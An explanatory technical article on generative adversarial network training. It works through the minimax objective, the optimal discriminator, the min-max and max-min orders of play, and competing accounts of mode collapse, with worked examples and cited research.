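# Max-min dynamics in GAN training and why the generator may keep only the most probable modes

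## The GAN game, mode collapse and the two orders of play

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data resembling a set of examples, such as photographs or scanned digits. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores real examples and generated samples on how real they appear. Training pushes the discriminator to separate the two kinds and the generator to produce samples that score well. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

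GANs are difficult to train, and their best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only one or a few kinds of sample when the data contain many. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, proposed that this may happen because training behaves as though the discriminator moves first, whereas in theory it moves second. Evaluating this proposal requires the mathematics of the game and a little game theory.

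Adversarial training is still in use, often as one part of a larger system. Flow-matching models turn noise into an image over many small steps, and *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers widely use GANs to distil them into faster models. The paper also uses a discriminator to fine-tune a finished flow model, which cut its FID (a measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better) from 8.26 to 3.63. The same group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), reached an FID of 1.94 with a single pass through the network. *TwinFlow* (2025) proposes a way to do without the separate discriminator, because existing few-step generators struggle to make good images in one step without a GAN loss. In audio, the survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) finds that adversarial losses are common in the tokenisers that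 turn sound into discrete codes.

### The objective and the optimal discriminator

Write G for the generator and z for the random noise it takes in, so that G(z) is a sample. Write p_data for the distribution of the real data and p_G for the distribution of the generator's samples. The discriminator D gives each sample x a score D(x) between 0 and 1. Both networks train on one objective:

V(G, D) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

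The first term averages over real examples and the second over generated ones. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. Both logarithms are of numbers between 0 and 1, so V never rises above zero. A discriminator that scores real examples near 1 and generated samples near 0 brings V close to zero. One that scores everything 1/2 gives V = log(1/2) + log(1/2) = −log 4, or about −1.386. (The 2016 tutorial multiplies both terms by one half, which rescales V without moving its optima.) The generator affects only the second term and gets information about the training data only through the discriminator.

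Suppose now that the generator stays fixed, and that D may take any value at any point, with no limit from the size of a real network. What should it be? Writing both averages as integrals over x gives

V(G, D) = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

The score at one point has no effect on the integrand at any other, so the discriminator can solve the problem point by point. At each x it maximises a log y + b log(1 − y), where a = p_data(x), b = p_G(x) and y is the score. The derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) is zero at y = a/(a + b), and the function curves downwards everywhere, so this is the maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

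D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets the formula statistically. If a fair coin decides whether x is drawn from the data or from the generator, D*(x) is the probability, given x, that it came from the data. This score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so it is 3/4 wherever real data are three times as dense as generated samples, whether x is a common or a rare kind of image. The score is below 1/2 where the generator produces too much of something and above 1/2 where it produces too little.

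### What the generator minimises

Putting D* back into V gives the value a generator ends up with when the discriminator replies perfectly:

max_D V(G, D) = E_data[log(p_data / (p_data + p_G))] + E_G[log(p_G / (p_data + p_G))]

where E_G averages over the generator's samples. This expression hides a familiar measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Let m be the even mixture (p_data + p_G)/2. Each denominator above is 2m, so each term equals a Kullback-Leibler divergence from m, less log 2:

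max_D V(G, D) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_G‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_G)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the two Kullback-Leibler terms. It ranges from zero, for identical distributions, to log 2, for distributions that do not overlap. The generator's value against a perfect discriminator therefore lies between −log 4 and 0. It reaches −log 4 only when p_G = p_data, and D* is then 1/2 everywhere.

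Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_G converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training improves p_G itself in small enough steps. The proof relies on V being convex in p_G. But real training adjusts the weights of a network, and V is not convex in the weights. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that there was no theoretical argument that GANs should or should not converge in that setting.

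A second difference in practice is the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, so the generator gets very little gradient. The 2014 paper instead has the generator maximise log D(G(z)), a "non-saturating" version that keeps the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients early on. The two networks then no longer share a single V, so an argument about who minimises and who maximises V applies to this version only by analogy. In both versions, the generator gains by raising the discriminator's score on generated samples.

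### Mode collapse

A mode is a region where the data distribution has a peak. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits forms at least one mode. A generator trained on MNIST has fully collapsed if it produces only 1s, and in the extreme case it maps every z to the same image. It has partially collapsed if it produces only 1s, 7s and 9s. Each image may still be excellent, so the fault can't be seen in a single image.

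Goodfellow reported that complete mode collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. In his examples of partial collapse, the generator produces images that share a colour or texture theme, or that show several views of the same dog. The 2014 paper had already called the problem "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

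In theory, the GAN objective penalises collapse heavily. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and treat each as a single outcome. Against a generator that draws only 1s, the optimal discriminator scores a 1 at 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 1/11 and every other digit at 1. The objective is then 0.1·log(1/11) + log(10/11), or about −0.335. A generator that draws all ten digits in the right proportions gets −1.386, which is much better because the generator is minimising the objective. Restoring the missing digits would therefore help a generator facing a perfect discriminator. Collapse may still happen because the assumption that the discriminator responds to the generator does not hold.

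### Best replies and the order of play

A best reply is the move that is optimal for one player while the other player's move stays fixed. D* is the discriminator's best reply to a given generator. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves (G′, D′) from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone:

V(G′, D) ≤ V(G′, D′) ≤ V(G, D′) for every G and D

The idealised GAN game has such a pair, with p_G = p_data and D equal to 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator cannot improve, since 1/2 is its best reply to a perfect generator. The generator cannot improve either, but only because every generator gets the same V when D is 1/2 everywhere.

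Other games may have no equilibrium of this kind. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player picks x to minimise f and the other picks y to maximise it. Wherever both slopes are zero, f is at a peak in both directions or a trough in both, so one player can always do better by moving.

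A Nash equilibrium treats the players as moving at the same time. The alternative is to let one of them commit first and the other reply, which makes two different problems out of one objective:

min-max order: min_G max_D V(G, D)

max-min order: max_D min_G V(G, D)

In the min-max order, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. The theory assumes this order, and the Jensen-Shannon result above applies to it. The max-min order reverses this, so the discriminator moves first and the generator responds.

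Moving second is never a disadvantage. Take any particular generator G₁ and discriminator D₁. By the definitions of minimum and maximum,

min_G V(G, D₁) ≤ V(G₁, D₁) ≤ max_D V(G₁, D)

The left-hand side does not involve G₁ and the right-hand side does not involve D₁. Choosing D₁ to make the left as large as possible, and G₁ to make the right as small as possible, gives the max-min inequality:

max_D min_G V(G, D) ≤ min_G max_D V(G, D)

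The two orders of play can give different values. Suppose one player chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise (x − y)², and the other chooses y in the same range to maximise it. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser sets x = y and the value is 0. If the minimiser commits first, its safest choice is x = 1/2, the maximiser then chooses 0 or 1, and the value is 1/4.

A minimax theorem states conditions under which the gap closes. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, for games in which players have finitely many moves and may randomise over them. As Zhao puts it, the order of play stops mattering once both players randomise optimally. Maurice Sion's later version covers a wide class of continuous games. Roughly, it requires convex sets of moves, at least one of them compact, and an objective that is convex in the minimiser's move and concave in the maximiser's. The (x − y)² game doesn't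 meet the last condition because its objective is convex in y, the maximiser's move.

The GAN objective passes the convexity part of the test when the players choose p_G and D directly, because V is linear in p_G and concave in D. This idealised game also has a Nash equilibrium, which is enough to make its min-max and max-min values equal, but equal values do not guarantee that the generator reaches the same solution under both orders. The convexity is lost once the players choose network weights instead. Jin and colleagues stress that the two orders generally differ for such objectives, and that the standard GAN is a sequential game in which the generator moves first.

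### How training actually proceeds

Nobody solves either nested problem exactly during training. The 2014 paper ruled out optimising the discriminator fully before each generator step, because it would cost too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. What developers run is some form of gradient descent-ascent (GDA), in which the generator takes small steps down V and the discriminator takes small steps up it. Let θ stand for the generator's weights, φ for the discriminator's, and η_G and η_D for their step sizes. In simultaneous GDA both networks compute their gradients from the same current weights:

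θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_G ∇θ V(θ_t, φ_t)

φ_{t+1} = φ_t + η_D ∇φ V(θ_t, φ_t)

In alternating GDA one network steps first and the other computes its gradient afterwards. With the discriminator stepping first:

φ_{t+1} = φ_t + η_D ∇φ V(θ_t, φ_t)

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_G ∇θ V(θ_t, φ_{t+1})

The only difference is the φ_{t+1} in the last line. This difference does not determine which network "moves first" in the game-theoretic sense, because the networks keep alternating steps. A single gradient step is also far from a best reply.

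The step-size ratio, γ = η_D/η_G, may matter more. A ratio above 1 makes the discriminator the faster player. Jin and colleagues observe that, for small steps, a ratio of γ is equivalent to taking about γ discriminator steps for each generator step. The original algorithm had a similar parameter, k, the number of discriminator steps per generator step. Its inventors set k = 1 because that required the least computation. In 2016, Goodfellow still preferred one simultaneous step for each player.

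*Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) observes that most analyses treat simultaneous updates, mainly because they are simpler to analyse, although alternating updates are the more natural choice in practical machine learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that alternating updates converge much faster than simultaneous ones near the solution of strongly convex-strongly concave games. They also found that alternation sped up GAN training in experiments.

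Gradient steps can fail to solve either problem, even in a trivial game. Let V = xy, with x minimising and y maximising. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With infinitesimally small simultaneous steps, the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With simultaneous steps of finite size η, it spirals outwards, because each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η².

The update rules therefore don't nest either the minimum or the maximum inside the other, and Goodfellow based his explanation of mode collapse on that ambiguity. Under the min-max order, the solution is a generator that samples from the data distribution. Under the max-min order, he argued, the generator's task is to map every z to the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. He wrote that developers use simultaneous gradient steps hoping for the min-max solution, but that the procedure "often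 behaves like max min".

He suggested in a few sentences that this "may" cause collapse, with no proof and no experiment that separated the two orders. If he was right, strengthening the discriminator's reply should bring missing modes back, and the modes that survive a collapse should be the ones the discriminator scores highest. Those may not be the most probable modes in the data, because the optimal discriminator's score depends on the ratio of the data density to the generator's density, so a rare digit that the generator neglects can outscore a common one.

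## The argument that the generator is pulled towards one output

Goodfellow's explanation depends on the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator. He reached it after ruling out a more common explanation, that the Jensen-Shannon divergence causes the generator to miss modes. GANs trained to minimise an approximation of KL(p_data‖p_G), which penalises missing modes very heavily, still kept only a few modes, so he looked for the cause in the training procedure.

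### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Against a fixed D, the generator minimises the second half of V, the only half that depends on it:

E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Each noise value z contributes to this average separately, through the score of the sample it produces. Goodfellow compared this to reinforcement learning in which each z is an episode with its own reward, whatever the generator does with the others. Variety does not in itself raise the average, so a thousand copies of one image that scores 0.9 give the same average as a thousand different images that score 0.9 each.

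The proof that collapse is a best reply takes a few lines. Suppose G may be any function, and let M be the highest score that D gives to any possible sample. No sample scores above M, and log(1 − s) falls as s rises, so every generator satisfies

E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))] ≥ log(1 − M)

The two sides are equal when G sends every z to a point that scores M. If only one point scores M, the best reply is a point mass, which puts all its probability on that point. Barnett (2018) wrote out this proof in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* and remarked that several earlier papers had claimed the result without proving it. His version assumes that D is continuous and that the possible samples form a closed and bounded set, as images with a limited range of pixel values do. Without some such assumption, a highest score may not exist.

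The same proof covers the non-saturating loss, because −log D(G(z)) also falls as the score rises. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still explains collapse this way, stating that a generator trained to fool the discriminator may ignore some modes if the others are enough to fool it.

Against a fixed discriminator D, the generator can always do best by producing a single top-scoring point, but this is the only optimal choice only when the top score is unique. If several points tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. At the game's equilibrium, D is 1/2 everywhere, so all outputs tie. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) describes a more practical case, in which the discriminator scores real samples from every mode close to 1. The generator can then score well while covering only one mode.

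This is the generator's problem in the max-min order. As Goodfellow observed, simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order, since each network computes its gradient as if the other's weights were constant. Hong and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to training the discriminator for only k steps instead of to its optimum.

The ambiguity gives no reason to expect max-min behaviour more often than min-max behaviour. Goodfellow's evidence for max-min behaviour was that, on toy data with several clusters, a generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

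### The term that standard training leaves out

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) applied the argument to single gradient steps instead of the order of play. They reasoned that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is a point mass, or delta function. Because standard training computes each generator step against a fixed discriminator, they concluded that each step is "a partial collapse towards a delta function".

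Their derivation shows what such a step ignores. Suppose that the generator has weights θ, and that the discriminator then takes K gradient steps from its current weights φ. Write φ_K(θ) for the weights it reaches, which depend on θ because the discriminator trains on the generator's samples. The value that the generator will face after this reply is V(θ, φ_K(θ)). Since θ appears in it twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

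dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂φ_K)(dφ_K/dθ)

The direct term, ∂V/∂θ, is the change in V if the discriminator stays fixed. The reaction term multiplies the shift in the discriminator's weights by the effect of that shift on V. If a generator concentrates its samples on one point, the discriminator will lower its score there, and the reaction term penalizes the generator for this before the discriminator changes.

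Standard GAN training uses only the direct term of the generator's gradient. Metz and colleagues point out that this remains true when the discriminator takes K steps between generator steps, because the gradient is still computed with the resulting discriminator weights held constant. Their remedy, unrolling, also computes the reaction term.

The game V = xy shows the effect of the reaction term. Player x minimises V and player y maximises it. Player y replies with one gradient step of size η, which gives y₁ = y + ηx. The value after the reply is xy₁ = xy + ηx², and its derivative with respect to x is y + 2ηx. This is the sum of the direct term, y₁ = y + ηx, and the reaction term, ηx. When x follows gradient descent, the reaction term always pulls it towards 0, its equilibrium value. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent lacks this pull and spirals outwards in this game.

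### A cycle with two outcomes

Suppose the data have only two outcomes, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the generator at first produces each half the time. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 and B at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. Because A scores higher, the generator's best reply is to produce only A.

The discriminator's best response is now to score A at 0.7/1.7 = 0.412 and B at 1, because every B is real. The generator's best response is then to produce only B. Every A is now real, so the discriminator's next best response scores A at 1.

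| Generator's output | D*(A) | D*(B) | Generator's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| half A, half B | 0.583 | 0.375 | all A |
| all A | 0.412 | 1 | all B |
| all B | 1 | 0.231 | all A |

From here the last two rows repeat forever. The generator has collapsed in every round after the first, and it never reaches the mixture of 0.7 and 0.3. It also spends as many rounds on the rare outcome as on the common one. It went to the common outcome, A, first only because it started with less than 70% A. If it had started with more, it would have gone to B first.

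Metz and colleagues describe the same chase in GAN training. The generator moves as much of its output as it can to the point with the best ratio, the discriminator responds by lowering its score for that point, and the generator moves again. They compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Alternating gradient steps of fixed size do not converge in that game. They add that whether the chase stops in a GAN depends on how fast each network changes. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) goes further and treats switching from mode to mode as the characteristic sign of mode collapse.

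The table assumes that both players reply in full, however, and neither network does so in training.

### Gradient steps are local

A gradient step moves a sample x a short way in the direction in which D rises at x, and the slope there gives no information about higher peaks elsewhere. Suppose a fixed discriminator has ten separate peaks, one near each kind of digit. If every sample could move freely, each would climb the nearest peak, leaving ten point masses. The generator would lose the variety within each digit but still produce all ten digits. In practice, all samples come from the same weights, so a change that improves one also shifts the others. This might move samples from one mode to another, but the best-reply argument gives no reason why it should.

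Small steps also do not always draw samples together. For example, if the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator's samples follow one with mean 3 and the same variance, the ratio p_data(x)/p_G(x) is exp(4.5 − 3x). The optimal discriminator's score therefore keeps rising towards 1 as x decreases and has no highest point. If samples had to lie between −10 and 10, the generator's best response to this discriminator would be to put every sample at −10, where there are practically no data.

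If three samples, at 2, 3 and 4, each take one free gradient step of size 0.1 on log(1 − D), they move left by 0.055, 0.003 and 0.0002. The leftmost sample moves furthest, so the samples spread out. On the non-saturating loss, the same samples move left by 0.245, 0.297 and 0.300, so they draw slightly closer together, even though the two losses have the same best reply. "Partial collapse" therefore accurately describes where the steps would end if the discriminator never changed, but it does not describe every step.

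### At an optimal discriminator, the missing term is zero

There is a more serious difficulty with the argument. Suppose the discriminator has fully optimised its weights for the current generator, and call those weights φ*. At a maximum the slope is zero, so ∂V/∂φ = 0 at φ*. The reaction term is a product with ∂V/∂φ as one factor, so it is zero too. This leaves

d/dθ [max_φ V(θ, φ)] = ∂V/∂θ, evaluated at φ = φ*

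Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967, shows that holding a perfect discriminator fixed still gives the generator the correct slope of the min-max objective. This is true if V varies smoothly with θ, the discriminator's weights lie in a closed and bounded set, and the maximum is unique.

For a GAN whose discriminator may be any function, that objective is −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_G). The direct term, which was supposed to pull the generator towards a point mass, is therefore the gradient of twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) uses this identity, and the convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues relies on a version of it for convex functions. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that as K grows without limit, their reaction term vanishes and the unrolled gradient becomes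 the ordinary gradient at a fully trained discriminator.

How can one gradient lead both to collapse and to the data distribution? The two-outcome example gives the answer. Let p be the probability with which the generator produces A. With the discriminator fixed, the slope of V in p is

log(1 − D(A)) − log(1 − D(B)) = log(0.417/0.625) = −0.405

At p = 0.5 the generator produces too little A, so it moves in the right direction when it lowers V by producing more. With a fixed discriminator, V is linear in p, and its slope stays at −0.405 all the way to p = 1. If the discriminator responds to changes in p, V follows a curve that touches this line at p = 0.5 and then bends upwards.

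| Probability of A | V, discriminator fixed | V, discriminator replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.344 | −1.344 |
| 0.7 | −1.425 | −1.386 |
| 1 | −1.547 | −1.152 |

The line has its lowest point at p = 1 and the curve at p = 0.7. If the generator moves all the way to its best reply, p = 1, the value on the line is −1.547, but the value once the discriminator replies is −1.152, which is worse for the generator than where it started. The line can never lie above the curve, because a discriminator that replies does at least as well as one that does not. Holding the discriminator fixed therefore never underestimates how well the generator will do, and the error is negligible for small moves.

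The identity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not hold for the non-saturating loss. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, at an optimal discriminator, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of KL(p_G‖p_data) − 2·JSD(p_data, p_G), which penalises missing modes only lightly. In the two-outcome example, training on this loss in small steps still converges to p = 0.7, because the slope is zero only when both outcomes have the same score.

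### Large steps and late replies

The direct term can therefore cause collapse only if the generator moves a long way before the discriminator is updated, either in one large step or in many small ones.

In the two-outcome example, p can be updated by gradient descent and kept between 0 and 1. If the discriminator is made optimal for the new p after every step, a step size of 0.1 brings p from 0.5 to 0.7, where it stays. With a step size of 1, p goes from 0.5 to 0.905, then to 0.049, then to 1, and from there it alternates between 0 and 1, which is the full best-reply cycle. The solution at 0.7 is unstable for step sizes above about 0.84.

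Updating the discriminator too late has the same effect as taking generator steps that are too large. If the steps are 0.1 again but the discriminator stays as it was at the start, each step adds about 0.04 to p, which passes 0.7 on the fifth step and reaches 1 on the thirteenth. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the discriminator keeping up when they wrote in 2014 that alternating updates keep D near its optimum as long as G changes slowly enough.

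Li, Madry and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, tested the distinction in a model simple enough for proofs. The data are an equal mixture of two bell curves on a line, and the generator produces a mixture of the same kind and learns its two means. The discriminator marks up to two intervals as real. They proved that if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's steps are small enough, the generator comes as close to the data as desired from almost any start in which its two means differ. One lemma in the proof rules out collapse by showing that means that start at least a small distance apart stay at least that far apart after each step.

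They then replaced the optimal discriminator with one trained by gradient steps. They placed the true means at −0.5 and 0.5, started the generator from a grid of positions, and ran 120 random starting discriminators at each position for 3,000 iterations. With the optimal discriminator, the generator reached the true means from every position except those where its own two means started equal. With the gradient-trained discriminator, it failed from those positions too and often from others, with the two means merging or stopping in the wrong place. An optimal discriminator can therefore prevent this kind of collapse but cannot undo it.

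More discriminator steps did not reliably help. If one of the discriminator's intervals lies entirely in a region where the generator produces too much, gradient ascent shrinks it to zero width, and it can never widen again. Extra steps only make this happen sooner. A neural network discriminator is not made of two intervals and need not fail this way, but the example shows that a discriminator can take many steps without approaching its best response.

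*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that any fixed number of discriminator steps will eventually be too few. Its example has one real point x, one generated point y and a linear discriminator that must keep their scores at least ε apart. As y approaches x, the discriminator needs ever larger weights to maintain this gap, but the gradient that would increase them shrinks, so the number of steps required goes to infinity. This is a harsh requirement, however, because the gap in score must stay constant while the points become identical. The optimal discriminator of the original GAN does not need to maintain such a gap, since its scores approach 1/2 as the generator approaches the data.

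Training the discriminator to its optimum every time would avoid the lateness, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that it can leave the generator with almost no gradient. Real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and generated images occupy another thin part that hardly overlaps with it. A perfect discriminator then scores every real image 1 and every generated image 0, and small changes to an image don't change its score. Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained image generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, and the generator's gradient on the original loss shrank towards zero. Danskin's theorem still gives the correct slope in this case, but the slope is zero, so the generator learns nothing.

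Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, changed the objective to avoid this problem. Their discriminator, which they call a critic, gives scores that have no upper limit but cannot change too steeply between nearby samples. At its optimum it measures the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance still has a useful gradient when the distributions do not overlap, so the critic can train to its optimum without stalling the generator. They attribute mode collapse to the generator's point-mass best reply to a fixed discriminator, and conclude that an optimal critic makes collapse "impossible". Their theorem does not prove this, because it shows only that the generator's gradient is the gradient of the distance, which does not rule out large steps or a start from which the generator can't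 recover. In their experiments the critic took only five steps for each generator step.

Experience with the original GAN supports the lateness account only to a limited extent. Goodfellow thought it was fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, because the discriminator's scores reflect the true ratio of densities only when it is optimal. On that view, taking several discriminator steps per generator step should help, but he reported in the same tutorial that this does not usually improve results clearly. Either a few extra steps still leave the discriminator far from its best reply, as in the interval model, or lateness is not the main cause of the collapse that developers see.

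## What changes when the discriminator moves first

The best-reply argument fixes the discriminator and finds the generator's best reply. A true max-min game also optimizes the discriminator's scores, taking into account that the generator will then produce whatever scores highest. This game is simple enough to solve exactly.

### Solving the max-min game

Let the generator produce any distribution, and let s be the highest score that D gives to any sample. The generator's best reply sends every z to a point that scores s. As Barnett showed, this leaves

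min_G V(G, D) = E_data[log D(x)] + log(1 − s)

The discriminator picks D to make this as large as possible. No real example scores above s, so the first term is at most log s, and

min_G V(G, D) ≤ log s + log(1 − s) = log[s(1 − s)]

The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The discriminator therefore can't guarantee more than log(1/4) = −log 4, and it reaches that value only if s = 1/2 and every real example scores 1/2. Its solution is thus D = 1/2 wherever there are data and any score up to 1/2 elsewhere. The min-max order has the same value, −log 4.

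The earlier example with two outcomes, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, shows why the discriminator flattens its scores. If it commits to scores of 0.583 for A and 0.375 for B, the generator produces only A, and V is −1.547. If it scores both outcomes at 1/2, V is −1.386 whatever the generator does.

Chen, Wang and Ge (2018), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via Primal-Dual Subgradient Methods*, derived the same discriminator through convex optimisation. They rewrote the game as maximising E_data[log D(x)] subject to D(x) ≤ 1/2 for every x. The objective increases with the score of each real example, so D = 1/2 on the data. p_G(x) is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint at x, which measures how fast the maximum would rise if that constraint were loosened.

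### The generator's reply

Once the discriminator is fixed at 1/2 on the data, the generator has many equally good replies. The table gives V for three of them in the two-outcome example, first with D fixed at 1/2 and then after the discriminator's best reply to each.

| Generator's output | V, with D fixed at 1/2 | V, after the discriminator replies |
|---|---|---|
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | −1.386 | −1.386 |
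| only A | −1.386 | −1.152 |
| only B | −1.386 | −0.702 |

The generator can solve its half of the max-min problem by matching the true distribution, by collapsing onto the common outcome or by collapsing onto the rare one. If D equals 1/2 on points outside the data as well as on the data, the generator can also solve it by producing pure noise. The max-min order therefore allows collapse but does not require it.

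The solutions of the two orders differ, but less than Goodfellow suggested. The data distribution is the generator's only solution in the min-max order, but one of infinitely many in the max-min order. At the discriminator's solution all real examples tie, so the single top-scoring point Goodfellow described does not exist. Barnett used a constant discriminator of 1/2 to show that V can reach −log 4 with a generator that does not match the data, and inferred that the max-min order "seemingly encourages" a single output. The proof shows only that this order allows a single output.

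The max-min order does not select the most probable mode either. If the discriminator scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.501, the generator's best reply is to produce only B, even though B is rarer. Errors in the discriminator might still favour A slightly. Underrating B by a small amount δ lowers the discriminator's objective by about 0.6δ, compared with about 1.4δ for A, so careless training is more likely to leave B underrated. But that effect would come from imperfect training, not from the order of play. The min-max order does rank the two collapses by probability, because a generator that moves first and can produce only one outcome does better with A (−1.152) than with B (−0.702).

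A Nash equilibrium is stricter than a max-min solution because the discriminator's move must also be a best reply to the generator's. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at D = 1/2, the slope of the objective with respect to the score at x is 2[p_data(x) − p_G(x)]. Unless p_G equals p_data, the discriminator can therefore gain by changing its score at some x. A collapsed generator facing D = 1/2 is thus a max-min solution but not an equilibrium.

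### A generator with only one output

The two orders have equal values because the generator can produce any distribution. Suppose instead that it can produce only one point and that the data are split evenly between A and B.

If the generator moves first and picks A, the optimal discriminator scores A at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and B at 1. Then

V = 0.5·log(1/3) + 0.5·log 1 + log(2/3) ≈ −0.955

Picking B gives the same value, and picking a point outside the data gives 0, which is worse for the generator. The min-max value is therefore −0.955. If the discriminator moves first, the earlier solution still applies, because a single point is always enough for the generator's best reply. The max-min value is therefore −1.386, about 0.431 lower than the min-max value.

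A Nash equilibrium would require the two values to be equal, so this game has none. The players' best replies keep switching between A and B, as in matching pennies. If the generator can choose between A and B by coin toss, the game has an equilibrium, because the generator's output then matches the data.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a similar chase never ends when the data are three equally likely points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator produces one point on the circle, and the discriminator gives high scores around one angle. Whenever the generator settles somewhere, the discriminator moves those high scores to a distant data point, and the generator follows.

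Their second example gives the generator three points, enough to reproduce the data exactly, and gives the discriminator three peaks. At this game's equilibrium, both players spread out over the three data points. But if all three generated points start together, they stay together when each player makes its best reply to the other, so the generator remains collapsed. After each round, the generated points sit close to a different data point from the round before. Both proofs use an objective without logarithms, though Arora and colleagues expected similar results with them.

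### Nash equilibria in restricted GANs

Real GANs lie between the ideal game and the one-point game. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) examined what happens when the generator cannot reproduce the data. They thought the equilibrium at p_G = p_data had little practical interest, because a generator that reproduces its training examples exactly has only memorised them, and because developers usually regularise the generator in ways that prevent this.

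In one example, the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ above 1. The generator is linear, G(z) = Wz + u, and a limit on W keeps the standard deviation of its output from exceeding 1. This game provably has no Nash equilibrium under the original GAN objective, even with an unrestricted discriminator. In one dimension, the same is true of the Wasserstein GAN.

The case σ = 2 shows why. The closest the generator can come to the data is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data are more spread out, so the optimal discriminator scores 1/3 at the centre, 0.69 at a distance of 2 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. If this discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would gain by shifting all its samples to one side. The best generator in the min-max order is therefore not a best reply to the discriminator that is optimal against it. The conference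 version, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (2020), also limits how far the generator can shift, and the result still holds.

Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that the Wasserstein versions of the game do have an equilibrium even with a mismatch, if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

They then tested whether trained image GANs end at a Nash equilibrium, where the generator cannot improve its objective while the discriminator stays fixed. They trained two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, and a GAN with the original objective and a smoothed discriminator, on both MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze each discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000. In all six runs, the objective, which the generator minimizes, fell quickly and the images lost their quality completely.

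Freezing the discriminator leaves only the generator to train, so these runs show how a real generator network responds to a fixed discriminator in the max-min game. The generator moved away from the data to images that scored higher, rather than settling on good images of a common digit or face. A discriminator at the exact max-min solution would never give such images higher scores. The experiment does not show what happens in normal training, where the discriminator would have responded long before 10,000 steps.

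Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker condition, the proximal equilibrium, that allows the discriminator a limited reply. It is a Nash equilibrium of the modified objective

V_λ(G, D) = max_D̃ [V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)·‖D̃ − D‖²]

Here D̃ is the discriminator after its reply, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from D. When λ is very large, the discriminator cannot move, and the condition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When λ is 0, the discriminator replies freely, and the condition describes the min-max solution. The norm measures how much the slopes of D̃ and D differ on the data.

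A repeat of the frozen-discriminator test with λ = 0.1 used 50 optimisation steps each time to estimate the discriminator's limited response. The objective now barely changed, and the images kept their quality. These successful GANs had therefore ended near points that are stable when the discriminator can respond slightly, which is closer to the min-max order than to the max-min order.

Training on the modified objective also raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The score is higher when generated images are recognisable and varied. It rose from 5.62 to 6.12 for the larger standard GAN and from 2.52 to 4.23 for the larger Wasserstein GAN. But the new method used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, so the extra steps may explain some of the gain.

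### Mixtures of generators

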